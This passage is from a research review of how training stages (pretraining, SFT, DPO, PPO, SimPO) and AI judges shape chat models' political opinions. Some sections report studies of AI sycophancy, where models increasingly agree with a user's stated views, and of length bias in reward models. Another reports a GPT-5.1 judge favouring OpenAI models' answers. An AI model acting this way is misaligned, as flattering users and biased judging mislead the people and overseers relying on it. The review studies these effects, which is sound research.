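Bhatia and colleagues turned prompts written by PRISM's participants into 550 test questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. Each checkpoint gave five free-form answers to every question, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 92% of them.

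They fine-tuned each of four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3, on two sets of example answers. The first, WildChat, contains real conversations with OpenAI models such as GPT-3.5. The second, Alpaca, contains about 52,000 short tasks with answers by text-davinci-003.

The same base model developed different opinions depending on which of the two datasets it was trained on. On immigration, training the smaller Llama model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, with nearly all of the rise in the first tenth of training. Training it on Alpaca left neutrality almost unchanged and raised support by 15 points. Nobody compared answers during this stage, so raters' choices cannot have directly caused either change.

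The content of the datasets explains the difference well. Among the examples related to the test questions, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of WildChat's neutral examples and found that 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions.

Alpaca's lean also isn't consistently left or right, because the dataset tends to support whatever the question is about, and the topics include both abortion and the death penalty. Bhatia and colleagues connect this lean to the known tendency of model-written training data to be too agreeable.

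### Was the later change minimal?

Next, Bhatia and colleagues trained these models on two preference datasets. HH-RLHF contains choices by crowdworkers, and UltraFeedback contains scores from an AI judge. They compared DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO) and simple preference optimization (SimPO). PPO is the usual form of reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. Like DPO, SimPO trains directly on the preference pairs, but it doesn't compare the model with its starting point. It scores an answer by the average log probability of its tokens, and it changes the model less once the chosen answer's score exceeds the rejected one's by a set margin.

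They conclude that preference optimisation caused "minimal to no value drift". This fits their results for HH-RLHF on abortion, where the model's stances stayed close to where SFT had left them. It is a poor description of some of the results for UltraFeedback, which are in percentage points here:

| Topic | Method | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | PPO | +5 | −5 | +1 |
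| Abortion | DPO | +7 | −13 | +6 |
| Abortion | SimPO | +11 | −10 | 0 |
| Immigration | PPO | +11 | −10 | 0 |
| Immigration | DPO | +2 | −12 | +10 |
| Immigration | SimPO | +18 | −17 | −1 |
| Climate change action | PPO | +20 | −18 | −1 |
| Climate change action | DPO | +1 | −10 | +10 |
| Climate change action | SimPO | +27 | −24 | −3 |

With only 50 questions per topic, the smaller changes may be noise. But the 27-point rise in support for climate action and the 20-point rise under PPO aren't minimal. On immigration, SimPO raised support by 18 points, more than the 15 points from fine-tuning on Alpaca that Bhatia and colleagues present as evidence of SFT's influence. The later changes look small mainly in comparison with the 38-point change from fine-tuning on WildChat.

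### A change of view or less hedging?

Almost all the new support for climate action replaced neutral answers rather than opposition, so the model may have kept the same lean and started expressing it more often. The size of the rise alone can't show whether the lean changed, but the balance between support and opposition helps.

Suppose the model starts with 40% support, 55% neutral answers and 5% opposition (these figures are invented). If training only penalises neutral answers, support and opposition should grow by the same factor. The table compares that case with the changes SimPO produced.

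| | Support | Neutral | Oppose | Support among answers that take a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40% | 55% | 5% | 89% |
| If only hedging falls | 61% | 31% | 8% | 89% |
| With SimPO's changes | 67% | 31% | 2% | 97% |

On these assumptions, less hedging accounts for 21 of the 27 points. It doesn't explain the other 6, because opposition fell when it should have risen slightly. Helpful answers to questions about climate change may tend to count as support. For example, a model that has stopped refusing will answer "What can we do to fight climate change?" with a list of suggestions, and even a plain list supports climate action.

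When a model that used to refuse a question starts arguing for cutting emissions, the cause could be a judge who dislikes refusals but has no view on the climate. In that case, the position the model argues for would come from SFT or pretraining.

DPO's results don't fit this account. On climate change and immigration, it moved neutral answers mostly into opposition, although it used the same preference pairs as the other two methods. One judge's views on climate would be unlikely to push a model towards support under SimPO and towards opposition under DPO, so the difference must involve the methods or chance. Tracking refusals separately from balanced answers at every checkpoint would make these results much easier to interpret.

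### Pairs with a clear difference in stance

Bhatia and colleagues explain the small shifts by the value gap, which is how much the chosen and rejected answers differ in stance. They describe each answer by its probabilities of support, neutrality and opposition, and measure the straight-line distance between the two sets of numbers. If the chosen answer is 30% supportive and 70% neutral and the rejected one is 20% supportive and 80% neutral, the distance is

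$$\sqrt{(0.3-0.2)^2 + (0.7-0.8)^2} \approx 0.14$$

A pair with one fully supportive and one fully opposed answer has a distance of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. In both UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, most pairs had a very small distance and differed mainly in style, which agrees with other researchers' findings on raters' choices.

However, to know whether a dataset favours a stance, one needs the average difference with its sign as well as the distance. The gaps can be tiny yet consistently favour support if the chosen answer is slightly more supportive in every pair, and they can be huge yet cancel out if half the raters choose support and half choose opposition.

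To see what a large gap would do, Bhatia and colleagues made their own pairs. For each of 9,453 prompts, a large Qwen model wrote one answer that supported a position and one that opposed it. The supportive answer was always the chosen one in one version of the dataset and always the rejected one in the other. The next table gives the percentage-point change in the chosen stance for the smaller Llama model after SFT on WildChat.

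| Topic | Chosen stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | −1 | +84 | +43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +1 | +90 | 0 |
| Immigration | Support | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +8 | +46 | +2 |
| Climate change action | Support | +5 | +44 | +24 |
| Climate change action | Oppose | +4 | +57 | +2 |

DPO could move the model's opinion almost completely in either direction. So preference optimisation can change opinions, and raters who consistently chose one side of clear pairs could have a very large effect.

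Some of the difference between methods may come from their learning rates, which control the size of each training step. Bhatia and colleagues used the recommended settings for each method, and DPO's learning rate was 20 times that of PPO and SimPO. They attribute SimPO's smaller shifts to its margin and PPO's to its penalty for moving away from the SFT model.

PPO sometimes had a large effect too. In a Llama model trained on Alpaca, choosing the answers that opposed immigration raised opposition by 37 points under PPO, compared with 26 under DPO. (Bhatia and colleagues print the same figures for a Qwen model, so one of the two sets is probably a copying error.) PPO's effect likely varies because it can only reward answers the model writes itself. A model trained on WildChat seldom takes a side, so PPO has few one-sided answers to reinforce, while DPO supplies them.

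Surprisingly, SimPO moved opinions slightly more with ordinary pairs than with artificial ones in which every chosen answer supported the topic. Support for climate action rose by 24 points with the artificial pairs and by 27 with UltraFeedback, where most pairs barely differed in stance. On immigration, the figures were 15 and 18. PPO also moved the model more with UltraFeedback. UltraFeedback has about six times as many pairs, so the model trained for longer, and its pairs may contain a slight but consistent lean. Still, if a shift of this size doesn't require a large gap in stance, something else about the chosen answers, such as whether they answer the question at all, is a strong candidate for the cause.

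### Can balanced ratings undo an earlier lean?

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested something close to the case where SFT gives a model partisan opinions and the raters who come afterwards are perfectly balanced. They reworded 200 OpinionQA questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans gave different answers, then trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on mixtures that ran from entirely Republican answers to entirely Democratic ones. After SFT, the copies' rate of agreement with the Democratic majority ranged from 0% to 99%, counting only questions on which they took one of the two sides.

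A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mixture brought every copy back to about even. DPO on a balanced mixture left the copies leaning about as much as before, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of answers from the other party to get back to even. So a chat model can keep a political lean through preference training even if the raters have none.

Training also exaggerated the partisan lean of the data. On questions the training data covered, a model trained mostly on Democratic or mostly on Republican answers agreed with that party more often than its data did. On other political questions, the models moved in the same direction, but less. These multiple-choice tests used a lot of opinion data, so the effects are probably larger than in ordinary chat training, where political questions are rare.

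### Agreement and safety at each stage

Researchers have traced a few related traits through the same stages. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy in three open models. One of their tests describes a user's background and beliefs, then asks the model to choose between two positions. These are the percentages of answers that matched the user's view:

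| Model | Base | After SFT | After preference optimisation | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |

Yang and colleagues emphasise that across their three tests, the SFT models were already at least 92% as sycophantic as the models after preference optimisation. That figure understates the importance of preference optimisation, because even the base version of Tulu 3 reached 78% of its post-optimisation score on this test. Of the 19.9 points that Tulu 3 gained from the base model to the end of preference optimisation, 7.2 came from preference optimisation itself. Olmo 3's biggest rise came later, in the final round of reinforcement learning. Only SmolLM3 fits the account in which SFT produces the whole increase.

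In another test, preference optimisation played a larger role. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) reports that agreement with a user's stated position rose in every open model it followed. The sharpest rise was at the DPO stage of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1, where the effect went from +19 to +42.

A preference for harmless tasks appeared at the same stage. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) gave models an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to decide between a harmless request and a harmful one. Olmo 3.1's base and SFT versions gave the two sides roughly equal probability. After DPO, the chat version gave a higher probability to whichever side led to the harmless request. The reasoning version went through the same stages but didn't develop this tendency. Nguyen points out that its preference pairs ranked the quality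 of reasoning rather than the assistant's conduct.

The subject of the preference pairs therefore seems to matter more than the training stage. A change at the DPO stage also isn't necessarily caused by human raters. Olmo's preference pairs came from models, as described earlier, so these two results show the effect preference data can have when no person chose any of the answers.

The best evidence from a major commercial model concerns safety. In a 2026 research update, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind applied only Gemini's SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the resulting models with the released ones, which had gone through every training stage. To the team's surprise, the two versions behaved very similarly on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and a programming task that invites cheating.

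None of these tests covered political opinions, and a model that handles dangerous requests the same way after reinforcement learning may still have become warmer or more willing to take sides. The team warns against applying the result to other model families or to future versions of Gemini. They also credit pretraining and SFT together, without measuring how much each contributed. Even so, Gemini shows that a chat model's character doesn't have to come from its last stages of training.

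### How much was there before any chat training?

SFT may just bring out opinions the model learned in pretraining. As reported earlier, the base version of Olmo 3 already leaned in the same political directions as its later versions. Ceron and colleagues also compared each version's stances with those in its training data. Across eight policy areas, the correlation was about 0.91 or 0.92 for the base model, 0.96 after SFT and 0.93 after DPO.

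These high correlations are weak evidence about which stage of training shaped the model's opinions, because the stances in all the datasets lean the same way politically. A model that had learned its politics entirely from pretraining would also match the SFT data closely. To separate the effects of pretraining and SFT, researchers would have to change the stances in one stage's data while keeping the other stage's data fixed.

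Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether cognitive biases come from pretraining or from instruction data. One such bias is answering differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" rather than a "10% mortality rate". They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two sets of instruction data, then trained every combination three times, a method they call cross-tuning. Models trained on the same instruction data should have similar biases if the biases come from that data, whereas biases from pretraining should be similar in models that started from the same pretrained model.

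Itzhak and colleagues scored each model on 32 biases and used a silhouette score to measure how well the models fell into groups. This score runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when models are closer to their own group than to the other. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, while grouping by instruction data scored 0.028, not much better than the 0.014 for random groups. Pretraining clearly predicted the biases better, although 0.104 is still low and the groups overlapped a good deal. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

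The two experiments measured different things, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the finding that WildChat and Alpaca gave the same model different opinions. A model can learn how to answer a question about immigration directly from example answers on that topic, but few examples demonstrate how to respond to survival rates. Itzhak and colleagues also trained most of their models with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights and may have limited how much the models could change. Perhaps SFT quickly changes how willing a model is to take a position, while pretraining has more influence over which position it takes. Repeating the cross-tuning experiment with political questions would test that.

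### Reward models that start with values

Pretraining can also affect the preference stage through the reward model. Christian and colleagues tested whether the contrast between "Love" and "Freedom" was part of a wider pattern. They used ten leading reward models, built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, to score single words as answers to 54 versions of questions about the best or worst thing ever.

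When the question was about something good, the Llama-based models ranked words about agency (individual goals and achievement), such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did. The Gemma-based models gave higher ranks to words about communion (relationships with others), such as "friends". Communion words still scored high in both groups, making up on average 5 of the 10 highest-scoring words in Gemma-based models and nearly 4 in Llama-based ones.

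These reward models started from versions of Gemma and Llama that Google and Meta had already trained to follow instructions, so the companies' raters might have caused the difference. But Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the pretrained versions, before any rater was involved.

The researchers then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same preference data and settings for both. The gap between the two narrowed early in training and then levelled off. It remained after training on about 77,000 preference pairs, and closing it took roughly 100,000 or more. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs.

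Preference data moves a reward model away from its starting values, but slowly. PRISM has about 27,000 comparisons, and a developer who trained a reward model on a dataset of that size could easily mistake a value of the base model for a value of the raters. A preference for words like "freedom" is very different from a position on immigration, so the size of this effect on political opinions is unknown.

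### Raters behind the example answers

Raters may still influence open chat models' opinions through the example answers used in SFT. OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 with human ratings, and text-davinci-003 wrote the answers in Alpaca. WildChat includes refusals by GPT-3.5, which raters and their instructions may have encouraged, and these refusals made Llama more neutral. In the checkpoints, the change appears at the SFT stage, before the new model's own preference training, but some of it may come from raters who worked for another company years before.

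Liu and colleagues found that opinions can pass between models even when the training answers contain no opinions. They had their partisan Llama models, the teachers, answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary tests, including one of school mathematics. They then trained smaller student models on those answers. In every combination they tried, students of the more Democratic teacher agreed with Democrats more than students of the more Republican one did. The students came from three model families, so the effect didn't depend on teacher and student sharing a base model. The teachers had unusually strong views, so an ordinary chat model would probably pass on less.

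A follow-up from Google DeepMind suggests that removing the suspicious examples may not help. The team trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's SFT data, with answers from different teachers. The traits it tracked included a tendency to doubt that the year is 2026. Training on Gemini's answers passed this on, but training on the original answers in Olmo's data did not. Replacing Gemini's answers on the roughly 7% of prompts where an answer mentioned a date removed the trait, but deleting those prompts had almost no effect.

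If political opinions behave like this, a developer could delete every political question from its SFT data and still end up with a model that has the teacher's politics. However, Gemini's tendency to express distress when users keep telling it that it is wrong depended more on the prompts than on the teacher.

Copying may also make models from different companies more alike. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked models for one-word answers and compared them with the most common answer across models. Olmo 3.1's share of matching answers rose from 23% to 54% during SFT and changed little afterwards, though part of that rise came from learning to answer questions at all. Similar opinions in two chat models are therefore weak evidence that their raters had similar views.

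The indirect route is hard to measure because companies rarely publish versions of their models from before preference training. With an open model, researchers could have the versions from before and after preference optimisation answer the same prompts, train a fresh base model on each set of answers, and compare the opinions of the two resulting models. Any consistent difference would be the part of the shift that preference training can pass on through examples. If the preference data came from people, this difference would measure the raters' indirect influence.

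Instructions to raters and developers' written policies can affect opinions at any stage, which makes the timing even harder to establish. OpenAI's request for "epistemic humility" may have influenced InstructGPT through contractors' example answers as well as their rankings. Yang and colleagues argue that if sycophancy mostly arises before preference optimisation, developers' choices of data are more to blame than human preferences. The same could be true of opinions. To find out, a developer could give the same raters the same pairs under two sets of instructions, one that asks for balance on contested issues and one that doesn't mention it, and train a model on each set of choices.

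## What do style controls and AI judges show about the raters' influence?

When a model's opinions shift during preference optimisation, the raters' choices are an obvious possible cause, but the timing doesn't show which feature of the chosen answers caused the shift. Researchers can investigate by holding style fixed, reversing some of the choices, or replacing the raters with a language model. They have mostly used these methods to study model quality and safety, so the results are only indirect evidence about opinions.

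### Adding style to the Bradley-Terry model

LMArena ranks chat models by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to its visitors' votes. A model can therefore climb the ranking by writing longer answers instead of better ones. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a remedy, which adds style to the formula:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma\Big(q_A - q_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k \propto \frac{f_k(A) - f_k(B)}{f_k(A) + f_k(B)}$$

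Here $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $f_k$ is the amount of style feature $k$ in an answer, and $\gamma_k$ is how much voters reward that feature. The features are length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. Because each difference is divided by the sum, a 20-token gap counts for much more between answers of 40 and 20 tokens than between answers of 520 and 500.

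Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. Once the formula included style, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the weight for lists was 0.111, more than three times as high as when length was included. The extra weight came from the length of the answers that contained lists, and a regression could overstate the effect of a political stance in the same way. LMSYS also warns that the weight for length may reflect quality. For example, explaining the reasoning behind an answer can make it both longer and better.

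LMSYS used the method only to rank models by quality. To study opinions, a researcher could replace the models' strengths with a term for the stance of each answer. If the weight on stance disappeared when the researcher added the style terms, style preferences could explain the raters' apparent political preference. The researcher would have to estimate the style weights from political questions, since raters' style preferences depend on the context.

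### When a style control removes a value

LMArena later extended the method to tone, again to rank models by quality. Arena's *Sentiment Control* used Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort answers into five levels, from very negative to very positive, and included both tone and the number of emojis in the regression. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Controlling for these features lowered the rank of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, and raised that of Claude 3.7.

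In a study of opinions, controlling for tone is riskier than controlling for length. Gemini's instructions describe a positive tone as "supportive" and a negative one as "mildly critical". Gemini is also supposed to ignore whether the content is positive or negative, but that is hard when an answer is about whether to support migrants.

Suppose raters who care about migrants give an answer 0.3 points for opposing a closed border and 0.5 points for speaking of migrants with compassion. If 70% of pro-immigration answers and 30% of anti-immigration answers are compassionate, the pro-immigration answers score 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5 points higher on average. A regression that controls for compassion gives an estimate of only 0.3, which leaves out 40% of an effect that came entirely from the raters' values.

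The same numbers would fit raters who like gentle wording on any subject, and in that case removing the 0.2 would be correct. The regression can't distinguish these two groups. A researcher could report the effect of stance with and without the control for tone, and treat the difference as unexplained. It would also help to record warmth towards the reader separately from warmth towards the people under discussion.

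### Correcting for length during training

A regression describes raters' choices, but not what a model learns from them. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, changed the training itself by charging the model $\alpha$ points for every token it writes. This adds one term to the DPO formula:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\Big)$$

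Here $\hat r$ is the implied reward, and $|y_w|$ and $|y_l|$ are the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers. If the chosen answer has 200 tokens, the rejected one has 50, and $\alpha$ is 0.01, the length term is 1.5. At the start of training, when the implied rewards are equal, the formula gives the chosen answer an 82% chance of winning, so the training update has 0.18 of its full strength. If the raters had chosen the shorter answer, it would have 0.82. Without the correction, it would have 0.50 in either case. The model therefore learns more from choices that length can't explain.

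Park and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, where the chosen answers averaged only slightly longer than the rejected ones (79.6 tokens against 75.7). A small model trained with ordinary DPO wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. With the correction, the answers stayed much closer in length to the SFT model's. Among models with the same average answer length, the corrected ones had a nearly 20% better win rate, as judged by GPT-4.

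Park and colleagues measured quality and length, not opinions. But the doubling shows that a slight skew in the data can produce a large change in the model, so a small average difference in stance between chosen and rejected answers could also affect the model's opinions.

A researcher could train one model with the length correction and one without it, then compare how each model's opinions shifted from the starting model's. Any part of the shift that disappeared with the correction could have come from length. However, the researcher sets $\alpha$ by hand, and if it is too high, training rewards short answers and the stances that are common in them. Before attributing the rest of the shift to anything else, the researcher should check that the corrected model's answers are about as long as the starting model's.

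Other methods correct the reward model instead. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a small model to predict rewards from length alone, then uses its predictions to remove the effect of length. In the simplest version of this idea, the corrected reward is

$$r_{\text{corrected}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - f(|y|)$$

where $f(|y|)$ is the reward predicted from length. *Beyond Reward Hacking* discourages the reward model from relying on length in the first place, and reports better results than from an ordinary reward model with a length penalty.

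Such corrections may not work on new questions. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested a length correction on data unlike those used to develop it. In one reward model, the correlation between length and reward rose from 0.37 to 0.44 after the correction, and in another it didn't change significantly. Researchers would need to test a correction developed on general chat before relying on it for political questions.

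### Rewriting one feature

Double rewriting, the method of Reber and colleagues described earlier, changes a single feature of an answer and compares the rewards. For an answer $y$ that takes stance A, the effect of the stance is

$$\delta = r\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,B),A)\big) - r\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,B)\big)$$

where $\mathrm{Re}(y,B)$ is the answer rewritten to take stance B. For answers that start with stance B, the rewriting goes the other way, and the researcher averages the results over many answers.

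Reber and colleagues tested the double-rewrite method on whether a film review starts with a vowel, which shouldn't affect the reward. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points. Rewriting the review again to start with a vowel left the score at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly showed no effect.

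Applying the method to several widely used reward models showed that comparing existing long and short answers greatly overstated the effect of length. One of the models was designed to fix another's length bias, and its improvement was smaller than that comparison suggested.

The paper studied features such as length, sentiment, complexity and helpfulness, but not political stance. The paper also acknowledges that it isn't clear how a reward model's sensitivity to a feature affects a chat model trained with it.

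The rewrites would be more useful if people judged them. A researcher could change only the conclusion about immigration in one set and only the compassion towards migrants in another. If supporters of immigration reward the compassion and opponents don't, compassion is probably part of how supporters express their values. If both groups reward it equally, it's more likely that raters just have a general taste for kind wording.

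### Reversing the raters' choices

Another approach is to alter the recorded choices and retrain. Movva and colleagues took LMArena pairs in which one answer refused a toxic request and the other complied, and swapped the chosen and rejected answers in up to 1,000 of the pairs with the strongest contrast. They then trained a small Llama reward model on the altered data. On a safety test where guessing would score 25%, its accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Its scores on other abilities, such as maths and following instructions, didn't change significantly.

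The prompts and answers stayed the same, so the reversed choices must have caused the improvement. Movva and colleagues tested the reward model's safety and general quality. They didn't test its political stance or train a chat model with it.

A researcher could adapt the experiment to opinions by collecting pairs of answers that take opposite sides on immigration, then training one chat model on the original choices, one on the reversed choices, and one on choices made by coin flip. The reversed choices stand in for raters with the opposite view, and the coin flips for indifferent raters.

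Reversing a choice reverses the preference for every feature of the chosen answer, including its style. If the pro-immigration answers were also longer, a model trained on the reversed choices would learn to write shorter answers, and its stance might change as a result. The researcher should therefore reverse only pairs with matching styles. As a check, they could train another model with the choices reversed in pairs that differ in style but not in stance. If its opinions moved just as much, style would be enough to explain the shift.

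This experiment would show how much the choices about stance affect the model, but not why the raters made them. To find that out, the researcher would have to replace the original choices with those of people with different views who judged the same pairs.

### Replacing people with an AI judge

If an opinion shift remains after an AI judge replaces the human raters, that doesn't necessarily mean the raters had no influence on it. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared human and AI choices in a well-controlled study, although they didn't measure opinions. They trained reward models on the same pairs of answers, using either the original human choices or those of PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model. They then trained a smaller version of PaLM 2 with each reward model and had people evaluate the results.

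| Result | Trained on human choices | Trained on AI choices |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the SFT model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the SFT model's | 64% | 63% |
| Replies rated harmless | 76% | 88% |

People who directly compared the two trained models' summaries and helpful replies showed no significant preference for either model. But models of equal quality can still give answers that support different positions on immigration.

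Both models tended to write longer answers than the SFT model, so answers can get longer without human raters. The judge was trained to follow instructions but not with reinforcement learning, so it is less likely to have copied raters' preference for length. It could still have picked up that preference from example answers.

The two sets of choices were also recorded differently. The AI's choices were probabilities, such as 60% for one answer and 40% for the other, while people picked one answer. A difference between the trained models could therefore come from how the choices were recorded as well as from who made them.

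### The biases of AI judges

Lambert describes AI-judged preference data as "low-noise and high-bias". An AI judge that slightly prefers long answers may choose them nearly every time, while people with the same average preference often disagree with each other. Suppose people choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. A reward model that learns this rate exactly will score the longer answer 0.20 points higher. If the model instead learns from an AI judge that chooses the longer answer 90% of the time, the gap is 2.20 points, or 11 times as large.

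*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 Turbo with human raters on the same pairs of answers. Its score, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how much more often than chance a judge chooses the answer with more of a trait, weighted by how often the two answers differ in that trait.

| Trait | Human experts | Human non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 0.30–0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
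| More structured formatting | 0.22–0.23 | 0.25–0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal language | 0.10–0.11 | 0.12–0.13 | 0.17 |

GPT-4 Turbo preferred longer answers about as much as the non-experts did. Replacing those raters with it would leave the length bias in place, and an opinion shift caused by that bias could persist. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that other AI judges, Gemma and Qwen, strongly preferred longer answers to research questions.

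*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) is the most detailed recent comparison. The researchers had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judge 27,734 pairs from Community Alignment, LMArena and PRISM, then used Movva and colleagues' method to find what each judge rewarded. The models agreed with the human raters about 70% of the time.

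Some of the disagreements could affect a model's opinions:

- Claude was the only judge that penalised answers for directly stating a personal stance or identity without a disclaimer about being an AI. The human raters didn't.
- GPT-5.1 and Claude were both less favourable than people to answers that complied with harmful requests, by about 6 percentage points.
- All three models favoured concrete structures, traditions and measurable processes over flexibility and uncertainty. People had the opposite preference.
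- GPT-5.1 chose answers from OpenAI's models 12 percentage points more often than people did. If those answers tend to share a stance, this could reward the stance even if the judge has no view on the issue.

The results also depended on the subject. On Reddit discussions about academic life and legal problems, GPT-5.1 agreed with users' votes only about 30% of the time, worse than chance. On the academic questions, it favoured long, formal replies, while people preferred short, informal ones.

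AI judges can also misjudge political balance. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), versions of Grok, GPT and Claude placed three test answers on a political scale where positive numbers mean left-leaning. Their average scores were +50.1 for a left-leaning answer, −62.3 for a right-leaning one and +15.5 for a balanced one. The judges were only rating each answer's position, so the scores don't show which answer they would choose, although *PoliticsBench* describes them as penalising the right-leaning one. The error on the balanced answer matters when a judge is used to measure a model's opinions. A constant error would cancel out in a comparison of the model before and after training, but if the error depends on tone, a change in tone could look like a change in opinion.

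If a chat model's opinions still shift when an AI judge replaces the human raters, the shift need not come from people, though people could still have caused it through the judge's own training.

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) reports that using human choices to correct an AI judge's biases works better than simply mixing human and AI judgments. This is useful to a developer who wants to match people's preferences, but it would not remove the raters' influence, because the corrected data would reproduce their preferences, including any political ones.

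### An experiment that could separate the causes

A more decisive experiment would vary the raters' politics and the style of the answers independently. It could use several thousand questions about immigration, each with one answer in favour and one against. In the matched pairs, both answers would have the same length, format and warmth towards the reader. In the unmatched pairs, each answer would keep the model's natural style, which might, for example, be warmer in the pro-immigration answers.

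The researcher would collect four sets of choices for the same pairs, one each from supporters of immigration, opponents of immigration, an AI judge and coin flips. The researcher would select the human raters for their views on immigration, not their party or demographic group, and these raters would not write prompts.

The researcher would then train two base models on the same example answers. Each model would get the same preference training separately for each set of choices and each kind of pair, making 16 combinations. Training each combination with five random seeds, which change details such as the order of the data, would take 80 runs.

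The next table shows what percentage of answers would support immigration after training if the SFT model started at 50% and each cause shifted that figure by 4 percentage points.

| Cause of the shift | Supporters, matched | Opponents, matched | Supporters, unmatched | Opponents, unmatched | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater values | 54 | 46 | 54 | 46 | 50 |
| A taste for warmth | 50 | 50 | 54 | 54 | 50 |
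| Both | 54 | 46 | 58 | 50 | 50 |
| Training itself, whatever the choices | 54 | 54 | 54 | 54 | 54 |

If supporters of immigration like warmth and opponents don't, the two groups' models will differ only on the unmatched pairs.

The matched pairs also show whether the AI judge has a political lean, because style can't explain its choices there. If the judge causes no shift with matched pairs but the same shift as both human groups with unmatched pairs, people and the judge probably both favor warmth. Repeating the test with a judge that has had no preference training would help show whether the original judge learned to favor warmth from people.

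Using two base models helps to separate the effect of the choices from tendencies inherited from pretraining. If rater values matter, the supporters' model should end up more favourable to immigration than the opponents' model with either base. An inherited tendency would make the results differ between the bases even when the choices are the same. A large dataset isn't a substitute for a second base model. Christian and colleagues found a large gap in values between Llama- and Gemma-based reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 preference pairs, though the training method may have helped preserve the gap.

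If the example answers are responsible, the shift will already be visible when the researcher compares the base model with the SFT model.

Two additions would make the results easier to interpret. Pairs on non-political subjects that differ only in warmth would test whether warmth changes the model's politics through bundling. Pairs with extreme differences in stance would test whether the training can move opinions at all. If even these have no effect, a lack of movement elsewhere shows little about the raters. DPO suits the second test better than PPO, although Bhatia and colleagues found that PPO moved stances more when its penalty was weaker.

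The human choices would be one of the main expenses. Lambert estimates that each human choice costs a dollar or more and each AI choice less than a cent. With 5,000 questions, two human groups and two kinds of pairs, the human choices would cost at least about \$20,000 and the AI choices less than \$100.

### How many answers and training runs it needs

A shift of 4 points is hard to distinguish from chance. If support is 50% in one group of answers and 54% in another, the number of independent answers needed in each group is

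$$n = \frac{(1.960 + 0.842)^2\,\big(p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big)}{(p_2-p_1)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times (0.2500 + 0.2484)}{0.04^2} \approx 2{,}450$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates of support. The number 1.960 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and 0.842 to an 80% chance of finding a real one. Comparing the supporters' model directly with the opponents' model needs only about 610 answers from each, because rater values would put them 8 points apart.

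Existing tests are often much smaller. Bhatia and colleagues, for example, had 250 answers per topic from each model. Even if those answers were independent, the test would reliably detect only shifts of about 12.5 points or more.

Several answers to one question also aren't independent, because the question's wording affects them all. If the correlation between those answers is 0.2, five answers per question provide as much information as about 2.8 independent ones. The researcher would then need about 4,400 answers to 880 questions, instead of 2,450 answers. Asking every model the same questions and comparing their answers question by question could recover some of the lost precision.

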